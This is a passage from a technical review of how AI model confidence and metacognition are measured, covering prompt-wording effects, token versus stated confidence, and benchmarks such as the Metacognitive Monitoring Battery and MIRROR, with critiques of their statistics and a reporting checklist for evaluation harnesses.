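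ConfidenceBench's prompt avoids this ambiguity by defining 25 as a random guess and 50 as a coin flip. With Dai and Wang's labels, the replies are better understood as ratings. Ratings are suitable for AUROC, which uses only their order, but their ECE partly depends on how a model interprets the scale. Answers rated "absolute certainty" are right only 79% of the time, which is overconfident however the scale is interpreted.

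The ambiguity is worse with a lower limit of 60. If a model outputs 80 for an 80% chance, the conversion turns it into 50%. This could account for some of the poor results on that scale.

GPT-5.2 evidently follows the scale's labels. When the researchers reversed them on MMLU, so that the lowest number meant certainty, its M-ratio on the 0–100 scale fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If it had kept giving high numbers to its surest answers, those numbers would have meant low confidence and the M-ratio would have been negative.

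### How much rewording matters

Other studies suggest that small changes of wording matter less. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared two ways of asking for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 factual questions. One prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other asked it to give a confidence score with its answer. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. Kale takes this as evidence that the confidences are reasonably stable.

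Calibration can change even when the correlation is high, because adding a constant to every confidence leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose that with one wording a model states 60% confidence on half its answers and 80% on the rest, and is right 60% and 80% of the time. With a second wording, it states 75% and 95% for the same answers. The correlation between the two sets of confidences is 1 and the AUROC is the same for both, but the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.15. Kale doesn't report the average confidence or the ECE for each wording, so a shift of this kind could have gone unnoticed. Han and colleagues found one in o3 after a slight change to their GSM8K prompt.

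A correlation of 0.85 also leaves about 28% of the variance unshared (1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28). Repeating the same wording would show how much of that comes from variation between runs.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured the size of the changes directly. They tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions and calculated

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of a question's confidences across prompts

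Xia and colleagues first varied only the instruction to answer, using ten wordings such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidences only where the answers had the same meaning. The robustness of stated confidence was 0.986, so a question's confidences typically varied by only 1.4 points out of 100. When they varied the request for a confidence, robustness fell to 0.913, a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The seven versions of that request used different numerical scales, different words ("probability", "confidence" and "certainty") and lists of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Changing the numerical scale or the key word generally mattered less than switching to phrases, and the larger models were more consistent. The paper lists the "certainty" prompt as a 0-to-1 version, but the printed prompt asks for a number from 0 to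 10, which may have added to the variation if the researchers ran it that way.

Clustering inflates robustness scores. A model that answers "95" to everything gets a perfect robustness score of 1, even though its confidence contains no information about any particular answer. The average can also hide large changes on single questions. On a question about the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten wordings of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

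The maintainers of a harness should therefore treat any change to the scale, the labels or the confidence request as a new version of the test. They should publish how much average confidence and ECE changed between versions, along with the correlation.

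## An experiment on token probabilities: the same answers in different contexts

Token confidence also depends on the prompt, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, measured the size of this effect in five open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They tested each model on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, without answer options, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

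Each model first answered every question with a guess and a probability, using Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label from that reply. They then placed the same answer after different texts and had the model compute the probability of each answer token without generating new text, so only the token confidence could change.

### One answer in three contexts

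Kim and Kang define token confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. This is the exponential of Cacioli's average log probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.432 and the token confidence is its cube root, about 0.76. Using only the first token's probability would give 0.9.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answered "Canberra". The three contexts differ in the prompt and in any text the software puts at the start of the reply. The last two columns are averages over the 20 combinations.

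| Context | Prompt | Reply begins with | Token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The question, then "Answer:" | Canberra | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | The question alone | Answer: Canberra | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | The request for a guess and a probability, with the question | Guess: Canberra | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence is 0.702 in every row because the stated confidences are the same. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence does in the first two contexts, and worse in the third.

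Kim and Kang compare calibration by subtracting the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of stated confidence. In the bare context, the average size of this gap was 0.304. Moving the answers to the "Guess:" slot changed the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. The method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. The method with the higher AUROC also changed in 8, or in 13 counting differences too small to distinguish from chance.

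AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so its rise shows that the new context does more than rescale them. In all 20 combinations, some right answers must have moved above wrong ones in that order.

Correcting the confidences afterwards doesn't remove the difference either. When a flexible correction was fitted separately in each context, the average Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. Fitting the correction in one context and using it in the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations, by 0.12 to 0.15 on average. A threshold for abstaining that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

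### The instruction matters more than the request for confidence

The "Guess:" slot differs from the "Answer:" slot in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the differences one at a time. The table shows the AUROC of token confidence for the same answers after four prompts and two labels.

| Prompt | After "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
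| Guess-and-probability prompt, with the probability request removed | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full guess-and-probability prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. After "Guess:", the request for a probability changed AUROC by only 0.002. The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, so Kim and Kang don't assign a fixed share to any part of the prompt.

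The most likely explanation is that chat models tend to answer a plain question with a sentence. A model with no uncertainty about the answer may still give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word of its reply, because a reply that starts with "The capital of Australia is" is more probable. Token confidence then reflects uncertainty about both the fact and the wording. An instruction to give only the answer removes much of the uncertainty about wording, and it raised average token confidence after "Answer:" from 0.185 to 0.562.

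The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When Kim and Kang presented SciQ and MMLU questions with their answer options, even the bare prompt included an instruction to reply with a single letter. The ECE gap then changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, and the method with the better AUROC always stayed the same. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE gap changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU.

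The bare context is also somewhat artificial, since it didn't produce the answers being scored. In a second test, Kim and Kang scored answers the models had produced with the short-guess instruction. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. A harness should therefore take token probabilities from the reply as the model generated it, rather than rescore the answer after a different prompt.

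### Larger models and base models

The effect is at least as large in bigger models. The ECE gap changed by 0.34 to 0.36 on average for Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and by 0.31 for Ministral-3-14B. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 made little difference.

For base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots, the average change was only 0.14, and the AUROC of token confidence rose in 9 of 20 combinations. This is consistent with the sentence explanation, because a base model usually continues "Answer:" with an answer. But base models often ignored the requested format, so Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the questions for one model and 16% for another.

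An earlier version of the paper, which covered three of the five models, reported a much smaller change of 0.09. It found the two methods almost equally well calibrated in the bare context. The earlier figure is an average of signed changes, so increases and decreases partly cancel, but this may not explain the whole difference. The evidence supports the direction of the finding better than its exact size.

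### Both scores and the label must refer to the same answer

Stated confidence, token confidence and the correctness label can be compared only if all three refer to the same answer. They don't if a harness measures the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 80%, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 5%. The 5% is the model's confidence in the correct answer, and its low value reflects the model's mistake. If the harness compares it with the label for "Sydney", which is 0, the model's token confidence will look well calibrated. A user who doesn't know the correct answer also couldn't obtain this number.

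Kim and Kang tested the effect of this error. Scoring the reference changed the ECE gap by 0.054 in the bare context and 0.224 in the "Guess:" slot. It also made token confidence look better than it is, raising its average AUROC in all three contexts, to 0.783 in the "Guess:" slot. In that slot, the reference's average token confidence was 0.460 when the model's own answer was right and 0.105 when it was wrong.

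### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main form of the correct answer received 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both are correct. The main form is also closer to how the models write, matching the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative.

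Correct answers received only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong answers from other models. In 46% of these pairs the two confidences were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. On TriviaQA, wrong answers received 1.9 points more confidence than correct ones when the first listed alternative was used as the correct answer. When a model had answered a question incorrectly, its own wrong answer received about the same confidence as the correct one.

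Obviously unsuitable answers taken from other questions received only 18% on average. The models therefore responded to the content of an answer, but they were much better at distinguishing plausible answers from implausible ones than correct answers from incorrect ones. A harness that uses one model to rate another's answers should test that procedure separately from the models' confidence in their own answers.

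### Why earlier studies disagreed

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Tian and colleagues as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than "logit-based methods", which use token probabilities. But their result came from comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples, not with token probabilities.

The result also depends on which score is used. In Tian and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement (0.071 versus 0.151), meaning it was closer to the actual accuracy. But agreement had a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve (0.865 versus 0.793), so it was better for choosing which answers to keep.

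Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion using real token probabilities. Their prompt asked for an answer of one or a few words followed by "certain" or "uncertain". This resembles the contexts where Kim and Kang found that token confidence ranks answers well. Ni and colleagues converted token confidence to the same two labels, using the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions. They then counted how often each method labelled right answers "certain" and wrong answers "uncertain". For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the labels were correct in 73% of cases for token confidence and 45% for stated confidence.

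This comparison favours token confidence, because only token confidence had a cut-off fitted to the dataset. Llama-2 answered 30% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched correctness in 70% of cases, which makes the 73% for token confidence weak evidence of self-knowledge. The ChatGPT result is more convincing, because token confidence matched correctness in 67% of cases, compared with 58% for calling every answer uncertain and 53% for stated confidence. Ni and colleagues also found, without using a cut-off, that token confidence generally correlated more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did. But stated confidence was at a disadvantage in that test, because a two-word scale can't separate the answers within each group.

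"Token probability" can also mean the probabilities of the digits in a model's stated confidence, as it does in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). After the model writes "0.", the software averages the confidences corresponding to the ten possible next digits, weighted by each digit's probability. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so if the model is equally likely to write 8 or 9, the result is the average of 0.85 and 0.95, which is 0.90. This is a finer version of stated confidence and does not include the probability of the answer itself.

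Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies, which used 15 methods. Of the 11 methods whose context was fully specified, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did. The review shows that studies with similar titles measured different quantities, but not how common each practice is, because it covered a targeted selection of studies. Neither stated nor token confidence is better in general, and a harness should publish both where it can.

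### The reporting checklist

Kim and Kang's checklist covers nine choices. The last column gives the average change in the ECE gap unless it states another measure.

| Choice | What to report | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | In the "Guess:" slot, answers produced by the guess-and-probability prompt had 0.187 more token confidence than the same models' answers to the short-guess instruction |
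| Scored answer | That token confidence and the label both refer to the model's answer | 0.054 to 0.224 if the reference is scored instead |
| Scoring context | All text before the answer, including the chat formatting, and where the answer starts | 0.287 |
| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities are combined | 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Correctness rule | The marking rule and the answer format | 0.181 in the bare context, 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot |
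| Metrics | A ranking score such as AUROC as well as ECE | The two scores can favour different methods |
| Estimator | The ECE formula and its bins | 0.027 or less |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the gap, from the same resampled answers for both methods | 5 of the 13 flips by AUROC were not clear of chance |
| Supplied answer | The source and exact wording of any answer the model is given to rate | Up to 11.4 points of stated confidence for a change of wording |

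A stricter correctness rule can favour the method that gives lower confidence. Suppose stated confidence is 85% and token confidence is 15% on every answer, and the stricter rule lowers accuracy from 49% to 39%. The ECE of stated confidence rises from 0.36 to 0.46, while that of token confidence falls from 0.34 to 0.24. If token confidence were 73% instead, both errors would rise by 0.10 and the gap between them would stay the same.

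The checklist has no entry for the share of replies left out, which was large for some base models, or for whether the model reasoned before answering, and a shared harness needs to record both.

### Models without token probabilities

If an API returns no token probabilities, the harness should leave the token confidence column empty. Agreement among samples can go in a separate column, since it counts all wordings of the same answer together, while token confidence applies to one exact wording. Comparing one model's agreement with another's token confidence would mix differences between the methods with differences between the models. Any ranking that includes closed models should use a signal available for every model ranked.

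The same-answer rule also applies to agreement among samples. Tian and colleagues scored the most common of ten sampled answers, which may differ from the answer given with the stated confidence. If the recorded reply is "Sydney", but 6 of 10 further samples are "Canberra" and 4 are "Sydney", the confidence to compare with the label for "Sydney" is 0.4. Using 0.6 would pair the confidence in "Canberra" with the correctness of "Sydney". Ten samples are probably enough for a first comparison, since Tian and colleagues found that using 20 did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration.

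### Reasoning before the answer

Kim and Kang tested only direct answers and turned off Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mode. When a model reasons first, its reasoning becomes part of the context. If the reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Sydney", the model will almost certainly write "Sydney" next. A high token probability then shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

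Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for seven models on MMLU, using the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. Reasoning raised confidence for every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE rose in five of the seven models, and in all seven on the questions where both prompts led to the same option. Accuracy on those questions is identical under both prompts, so the increase must come from the change in confidence. GPT-4o's ECE, for example, fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on all questions but rose from 0.07 to 0.09 on those with matching answers.

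*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that reasoning also made token confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in models that answer questions about images, even where accuracy improved. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in a similar model prompted to do so. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable measure of confidence and often improved, while the results for self-reported confidence were mixed. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

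Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning does not easily solve the problem. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that uses these averages to filter out weak chains, and found that much of what the method detected was chain length. For reasoning models, agreement is therefore the better measure to report alongside stated confidence. A harness that still publishes token confidence for these models should keep it separate from the results for direct answers.

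## The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery and MIRROR: whether models act on their confidence

Calibration scores don't show whether a model acts on its confidence. A test of metacognition therefore gives the model a choice that should depend on how sure it is, such as withdrawing an answer, betting on it or asking for help. The test checks whether the model chooses differently when its answer is wrong. AA-Omniscience lets a model decline to answer, but then there is no answer to check.

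### Keep or withdraw

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for the answer first. The Battery has 524 items in six tasks, and 20 models each answered every item once, for a total of 10,480 evaluations.

| Task | Items | Example of what the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Extends an invented word to a new object |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judges whether a claim is true, with a confidence from 1 to 5 |
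| Social cognition | 116 | Works out what a speaker implies |
| Attention | 60 | Interprets an ambiguous passage |
| Executive function | 88 | Says whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger |
| Prospective regulation | 72 | Chooses to answer, take a hint or decline before answering |

In the first five tasks, the prompt asks the model to keep or withdraw its answer, and to bet or not bet that it is correct. The main index is

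withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

If a model withdraws 40 of its 100 wrong answers and 40 of its 400 right ones, its delta is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points. A delta of zero means the model withdraws wrong and right answers at the same rate.

The delta also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. Suppose a model's levels of doubt about its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart. If it withdraws every answer with doubt above the midpoint between the centres, it withdraws 69% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones, so its delta is 38 points. If its cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations higher, it withdraws 16% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and its delta falls to about 14 points. Its doubt distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases. The sample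 prompts attach no points to keeping or withdrawing answers, so they give no reason to prefer either cut-off.

### The three profiles

Cacioli sorts models into three profiles. Four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think showed "blanket confidence", keeping at least 95% of their answers. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed "blanket withdrawal", keeping 10% or less. Eight models showed "selective sensitivity", defined as a delta of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest delta, at 39.4 points. The other six models fit none of the profiles overall.

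These categories are fragile. The cautious model in the example above would narrowly miss the 15-point threshold. A model that was 96% accurate and withdrew all of its wrong answers and no others would meet the numerical thresholds for both blanket confidence and selective sensitivity. Cacioli describes the thresholds as stable, but reports that moving them by five points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

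Cacioli interprets blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control. This pattern is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that can't recognise its errors would also keep all its answers.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalyzes the same data using checks from personality questionnaires, where psychologists use them to detect people who answer in a fixed pattern. Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Among the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18 and was statistically significant in 14 models. Three of the five "blanket confidence" models passed, so at least one of them must have kept its right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones. However, the checks are easy to pass, since a simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random also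 passed.

DeepSeek-R1's results need checking before anyone interprets them. It scored 100% on four tasks, including six trick items that 17 of the 20 models all got wrong, yet it withdrew over 90% of its answers. It both withdrew and bet on 37% of its correct answers. Cacioli suggests that long reasoning made the model cautious, but it may have misunderstood "withdraw", or the software may have parsed its replies incorrectly.

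### Independent ranks and very few errors

The data suggest that accuracy is a poor predictor of a model's withdraw delta, although the Battery paper describes the two rankings as "largely inverted". The paper reports a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and delta, whereas a full inversion would give −1. Even the 12 models in the table that illustrates the inversion have a rank correlation of only about −0.19. Some models do rank very differently on the two measures. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 was first on accuracy but ninth on delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13th on accuracy and second on delta. The paper also cites the inverse ranking in the earlier study of four open-weight models as support, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that result.

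The ranking by delta depends on very few wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.7% on the executive function task, so it got 2 of the 88 items wrong. Its delta there was 93.0 points, which is consistent with withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its delta would have been 43.0. Assuming equal weights, its average over the five tasks would have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4, moving it from first place to fourth. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 items right, so it has no delta on this task. A harness should publish the number of wrong answers behind each delta.

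Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, tested eight models with only 10 to 24 items per task. The main result is a 47-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on two confidence tasks, 88 and 41. The lower score comes from 12 factual questions. Flash stated 100% confidence on 11 of them and 95% on the other, and the software marked eight answers right. It marked a correct list of the 1998 Nobel laureates in physics wrong because a middle initial kept the list from matching the reference answer. With 12 items, one such error adds about 0.08 to the Brier score, or 8 points on a scale of 100.

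The two scores also use different formulas, so the 47-point gap does not measure a difference on one scale. Oliveira calls the instrument exploratory and reports that four of its five tasks had very low reliability. The size of the gap therefore means little, although Flash's confidence was nearly constant across the 12 questions.

### What a correlation of 0.17 can show

The Battery's sixth task tests whether a model regulates its behaviour before it answers. Answering directly earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, taking a hint earns half a point, and declining earns a quarter. Even if a hint guarantees the right answer, a model maximises its expected score by answering directly whenever it is more than 50% sure.

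Cacioli compared each model's withdraw delta with the share of questions it answered directly. The correlation was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). The paper presents this as weak evidence that monitoring and regulation are separate abilities, and relies more on individual cases. Sonnet 4.6, for example, had the highest delta but answered 98.6% of the questions directly, so Cacioli concludes that it monitors without regulating.

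The share of direct answers doesn't measure how well a model regulates itself. Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies that about 65 of its 71 direct answers were right, so answering nearly everything was close to the best policy. Taking hints on just the six questions it got wrong would have raised its score only to about 0.95. Gemma 27B answered only 36% directly, which Cacioli counts as regulation, but the figure doesn't show whether it asked for help on the questions where it needed it.

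Twenty models are also too few to distinguish no relationship from a fairly strong one. By Cacioli's calculation, a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only 62% of the time, and one of 0.3 only 25% of the time. Detecting 0.3 with 80% power would take about 85 models. The 20 models also come from only a few families, and models in the same family probably answer in similar ways, so the effective sample is even smaller.

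A better test would estimate regulation separately for each model, using all 72 items. The harness could require an answer to every question in a separate run, then check whether the model had requested more hints on the questions it got wrong.

### MIRROR's levels and channels

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests self-knowledge at four levels. The first two test whether a model knows how well it does in a single subject and whether that knowledge carries over to tasks that need the subject implicitly. The third tests whether the model can predict its performance on tasks that combine two subjects, and the fourth tests whether it uses what it knows to act differently. The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight subjects, plus 597 longer tasks. Wang ran it on 16 models, though not all of them in every experiment, for about 250,000 evaluation instances.

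MIRROR puts the same questions to a model through five channels, each in a fresh conversation.

| Channel | What the prompt offers | Choice with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | Stake 1 to 10 points, won if right and lost if wrong | Stake 10 if more than 50% sure, otherwise 1 |
| Opt-out | +3 if right, −1 if wrong, +1 for skipping | Answer if more than 50% sure |
| Difficulty | Hard question: +5 or −3. Easy question: +1 or 0 | With a 90% chance on the easy one, take the hard one if more than 49% sure |
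| Tools | A calculator, web search, an expert or a flag for review | No points stated |
| Natural | The question alone | None, as software counts hedges and measures length |

Using several channels is useful because a result that appears in only one may come from that channel's wording. But the wager measures confidence poorly. A model that is 60% sure should stake all 10 points, which MIRROR's calibration scores then treat as 100% confidence. Wang acknowledges that the wager's scoring rule isn't proper and doesn't base the main conclusions on it.

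The "MIRROR gap" has a more basic problem, which is that it is calculated without using the models' confidence. It is the difference between a model's accuracy in the wager channel and its accuracy in the natural channel. Wang interprets the average gap of 17 points as overconfidence, but it only means that the models got more answers marked right when they had to bet and use a fixed format. In a check on three models, a fixed format without a bet accounted for 4 points of the difference on average, and the bet for another 10.

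The natural accuracies look unreliable. Wang describes the questions as multiple-choice with four options, yet two models scored about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 43%, higher than the 39% scored by one with 405 billion. Failures to extract answers from free text probably explain some of this.

The third level provides better evidence of overconfidence. On 112 tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average stated confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%.

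### Whether self-knowledge improves decisions

MIRROR's main experiment uses tasks with two parts from different subjects. For each model, Wang labels a subject "weak" if the model's natural accuracy in that subject was below the model's own median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-subject parts that the model answered alone and got wrong. Passing a part to a tool or a person doesn't count as a failure.

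There are four conditions. The failure rate in the table is an average over 16 models. The last two columns cover 11 of those models and include all subjects.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Answered alone (%) | Right when answered alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.600 | 90 | 36 |
| Model also sees its own scores | 0.605 | 85 | 37 |
| Scores and an instruction to use them | 0.514 | 77 | 38 |
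| Software passes on weak-subject parts | 0.143 | 46 | 46 |

Giving models their scores did not reduce the failure rate. Wang concludes that models have information about their limits but do not use it when acting, and that only an external constraint helps.

The fall to 0.143 largely follows from how the failure rate is defined, so it is not evidence for this. The software takes away the weak-subject parts, and the rate counts only failures on those parts. If the software enforced the rule perfectly, the rate would be zero for any model. The comparison with other methods has the same flaw. Wang finds that passing on the answers a model is least confident in leaves far more failures than passing on whole subjects. But the confidence method selects answers from all subjects, and the failure rate doesn't count the failures this method prevents outside the weak ones.

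The third condition does test control, and the models responded to it. Their failure rate fell by a statistically significant 9 points. The share of parts they answered alone was 13.3 percentage points lower than in the first condition, and the share they answered alone and got right was 3.6 points lower. If their other answers stayed the same, about 27% of the parts they gave up would have been right, compared with 36% of all the parts they had answered. The same calculation gives 26% for the software, so the models were about as selective as the software but gave up fewer parts.

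Whether the models should have passed on more parts depends on the drawbacks of getting help. The failure rate ignores these drawbacks, so a model that passed on everything would get a perfect score of zero. Wang's estimates of overall success are more informative. If the tool or person is right half the time, the software raises the share of parts completed correctly from 37% to 47%. Passing on a random half of the parts would raise it to about 44%, because the tool or person is more accurate than the models. The subject scores therefore add about 4 of the 10 points.

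Some of the underlying figures are implausible. Wang attributes DeepSeek-V3's failure rate of 1.000 to the model always answering alone, but that rate also requires every one of those answers to be wrong. Mistral Large's rate fell from 0.91 to 0.26 when Wang raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 on a smaller set of tasks. API failures left about 28% of the parts in the main experiment missing. If all missing parts count as wrong, the reduction from the first condition to the fourth is 56% instead of the headline 76%.

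The secondary "Knowing-Doing Index" is also reversed. It is the MIRROR gap minus (1 − failure rate), and Wang takes a negative value to mean that a model knows better than it acts. But with the average gap of 0.17, a model that never failed would score −0.83, while one that always failed would score +0.17. The negative values for 13 of the 16 models are therefore not evidence of a gap between knowing and doing.

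### What people can serve as a baseline for

In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave 12 models and 460 people seven tasks that cover monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. The researchers report that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and that highly accurate models often approved their own errors. Most models gave usable confidence estimates but did not act on them suitably, and only one combined good calibration with rational betting. People also had a gap between their confidence and their actions, which came from loss aversion, whereas the models' gap came from overconfidence. People clearly outperformed the models only at noticing that a question needed clarification. The published summary gives no scores or error margins, so the size of these differences is unknown.

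A human baseline can show that a task is possible and that its scoring rewards sensible behaviour. A baseline of 460 people can also show how much individuals differ, which ConfidenceBench's single volunteer could not. It doesn't show how a perfect test-taker would behave, because people have biases. Suppose a person is 60% sure of an answer and can win or lose 10 points by betting on it. The expected gain is 2 points. If losses feel twice as bad as equal gains, the bet feels worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points, and the person declines. A scorer would record a failure of control, although the person's confidence may have been accurate.

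Comparisons between people and models also require both to have similar accuracy. In MIRROR's pilot, 20 people had a confident failure rate of zero, far below the best model's 0.387. But they also got nearly all of the ordinary questions right, which left few mistakes they could have made confidently, so the result is weak evidence about their self-control. Even if people and models behaved alike, they might not share a mechanism, since a model may have learned from human text when it is customary to express doubt.

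### When AUROC and M-ratio disagree

The monitoring scores M-ratio and AUROC can also rank models differently, because only M-ratio adjusts for task sensitivity. The table shows two hypothetical models on a two-choice task, assuming equal-width bell curves and no bias towards either answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity, meta-d′ | 1.4 | 1.0 |
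| M-ratio | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A's confidence loses some of the evidence that went into its answers, while B's uses all of it. A's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones better, because A has much more evidence to begin with. Using all of that evidence would raise A's AUROC to 0.80 without changing any answers, whereas B is already at its limit of 0.66. A is therefore the better choice for someone deciding which answers to check. It is also the better starting point for a developer who wants to improve a model's confidence, since the M-ratio shows that A's has room to improve.

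M-ratio relies on assumptions from human experiments. The task must offer two alternatives, the evidence must follow the assumed bell curves, and the confidence should draw on the same evidence as the answer. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers have recently challenged the claim that M-ratio is fully independent of task sensitivity and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Human experiments often repeat stimuli of similar difficulty, whereas benchmark questions range from trivial to nearly impossible, so a model that only recognises hard questions can appear good at monitoring its own answers.

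Open answers fail the first of these assumptions, and Cacioli's corrected data on token confidence also fail the assumption of equal widths. The ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for right ones ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across the four models, where equal widths would give 1. When Cacioli calculated M-ratios for these open answers anyway, they ranked the models in almost the same order as this ratio did (a rank correlation of 0.95). The apparent differences in metacognition mostly reflected the shape of the confidence distributions. A shared harness should therefore report M-ratio only for two-choice tasks.

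## A test of whether confidence is about the model or the question

Some questions are hard for nearly every model. A model that recognises them from their topic or wording can get a good AUROC by giving them low confidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that this can make confidence more reliable without any self-knowledge. The same approach would help in tests of whether models act on their confidence, since a model could withdraw its answers to questions that look hard.

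Whether confidence reflects the model or the question matters a lot when a system sends each question to the most confident of several models, because a question's general difficulty doesn't show which model will get it right. A user deciding which answers to check can use low confidence as a warning almost equally well in either case.

### Two calibrated models and four questions

| Question | A's confidence | A's answer | B's confidence | B's answer |
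|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | right | 100% | right |
| 2 | 50% | right | 50% | wrong |
| 3 | 50% | wrong | 50% | right |
| 4 | 0% | wrong | 0% | wrong |

Both models are perfectly calibrated (ECE of 0) and have an AUROC of 0.875. But on questions 2 and 3, the only ones where the choice of model matters, the confidences are equal. B's confidences also predict which questions A answers correctly exactly as well as A's own do.

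Now suppose A had stated 100% on question 2 and 0% on question 3, and B the reverse. The more confident model would have been right both times. This would be evidence of self-knowledge, because A's confidences would have predicted perfectly whether A was right, while B's would have predicted it no better than chance.

### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) looked for this pattern in 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individuated metacognition here means a model's ability to judge what it in particular can do on a question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models explains.

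The test used six benchmarks with 421 to 1,000 questions each. For every question, the model was told what it would be asked and had to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without extra material, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution. On five of the benchmarks, when the model had answered a question correctly with the material, it was also asked afterwards whether it could have done so without it.

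The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no replies can be low even when the models rank the questions identically by difficulty. If one model says yes to the easiest 90 of 100 questions and the other only to the easiest 20, the correlation is 0.17. Moran and Whiting therefore use the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has hidden confidence levels that follow a bell curve, and that it says yes when its confidence is above its own cut-off. This method estimates the correlation between the two models' hidden confidence levels, which is 1 in this example.

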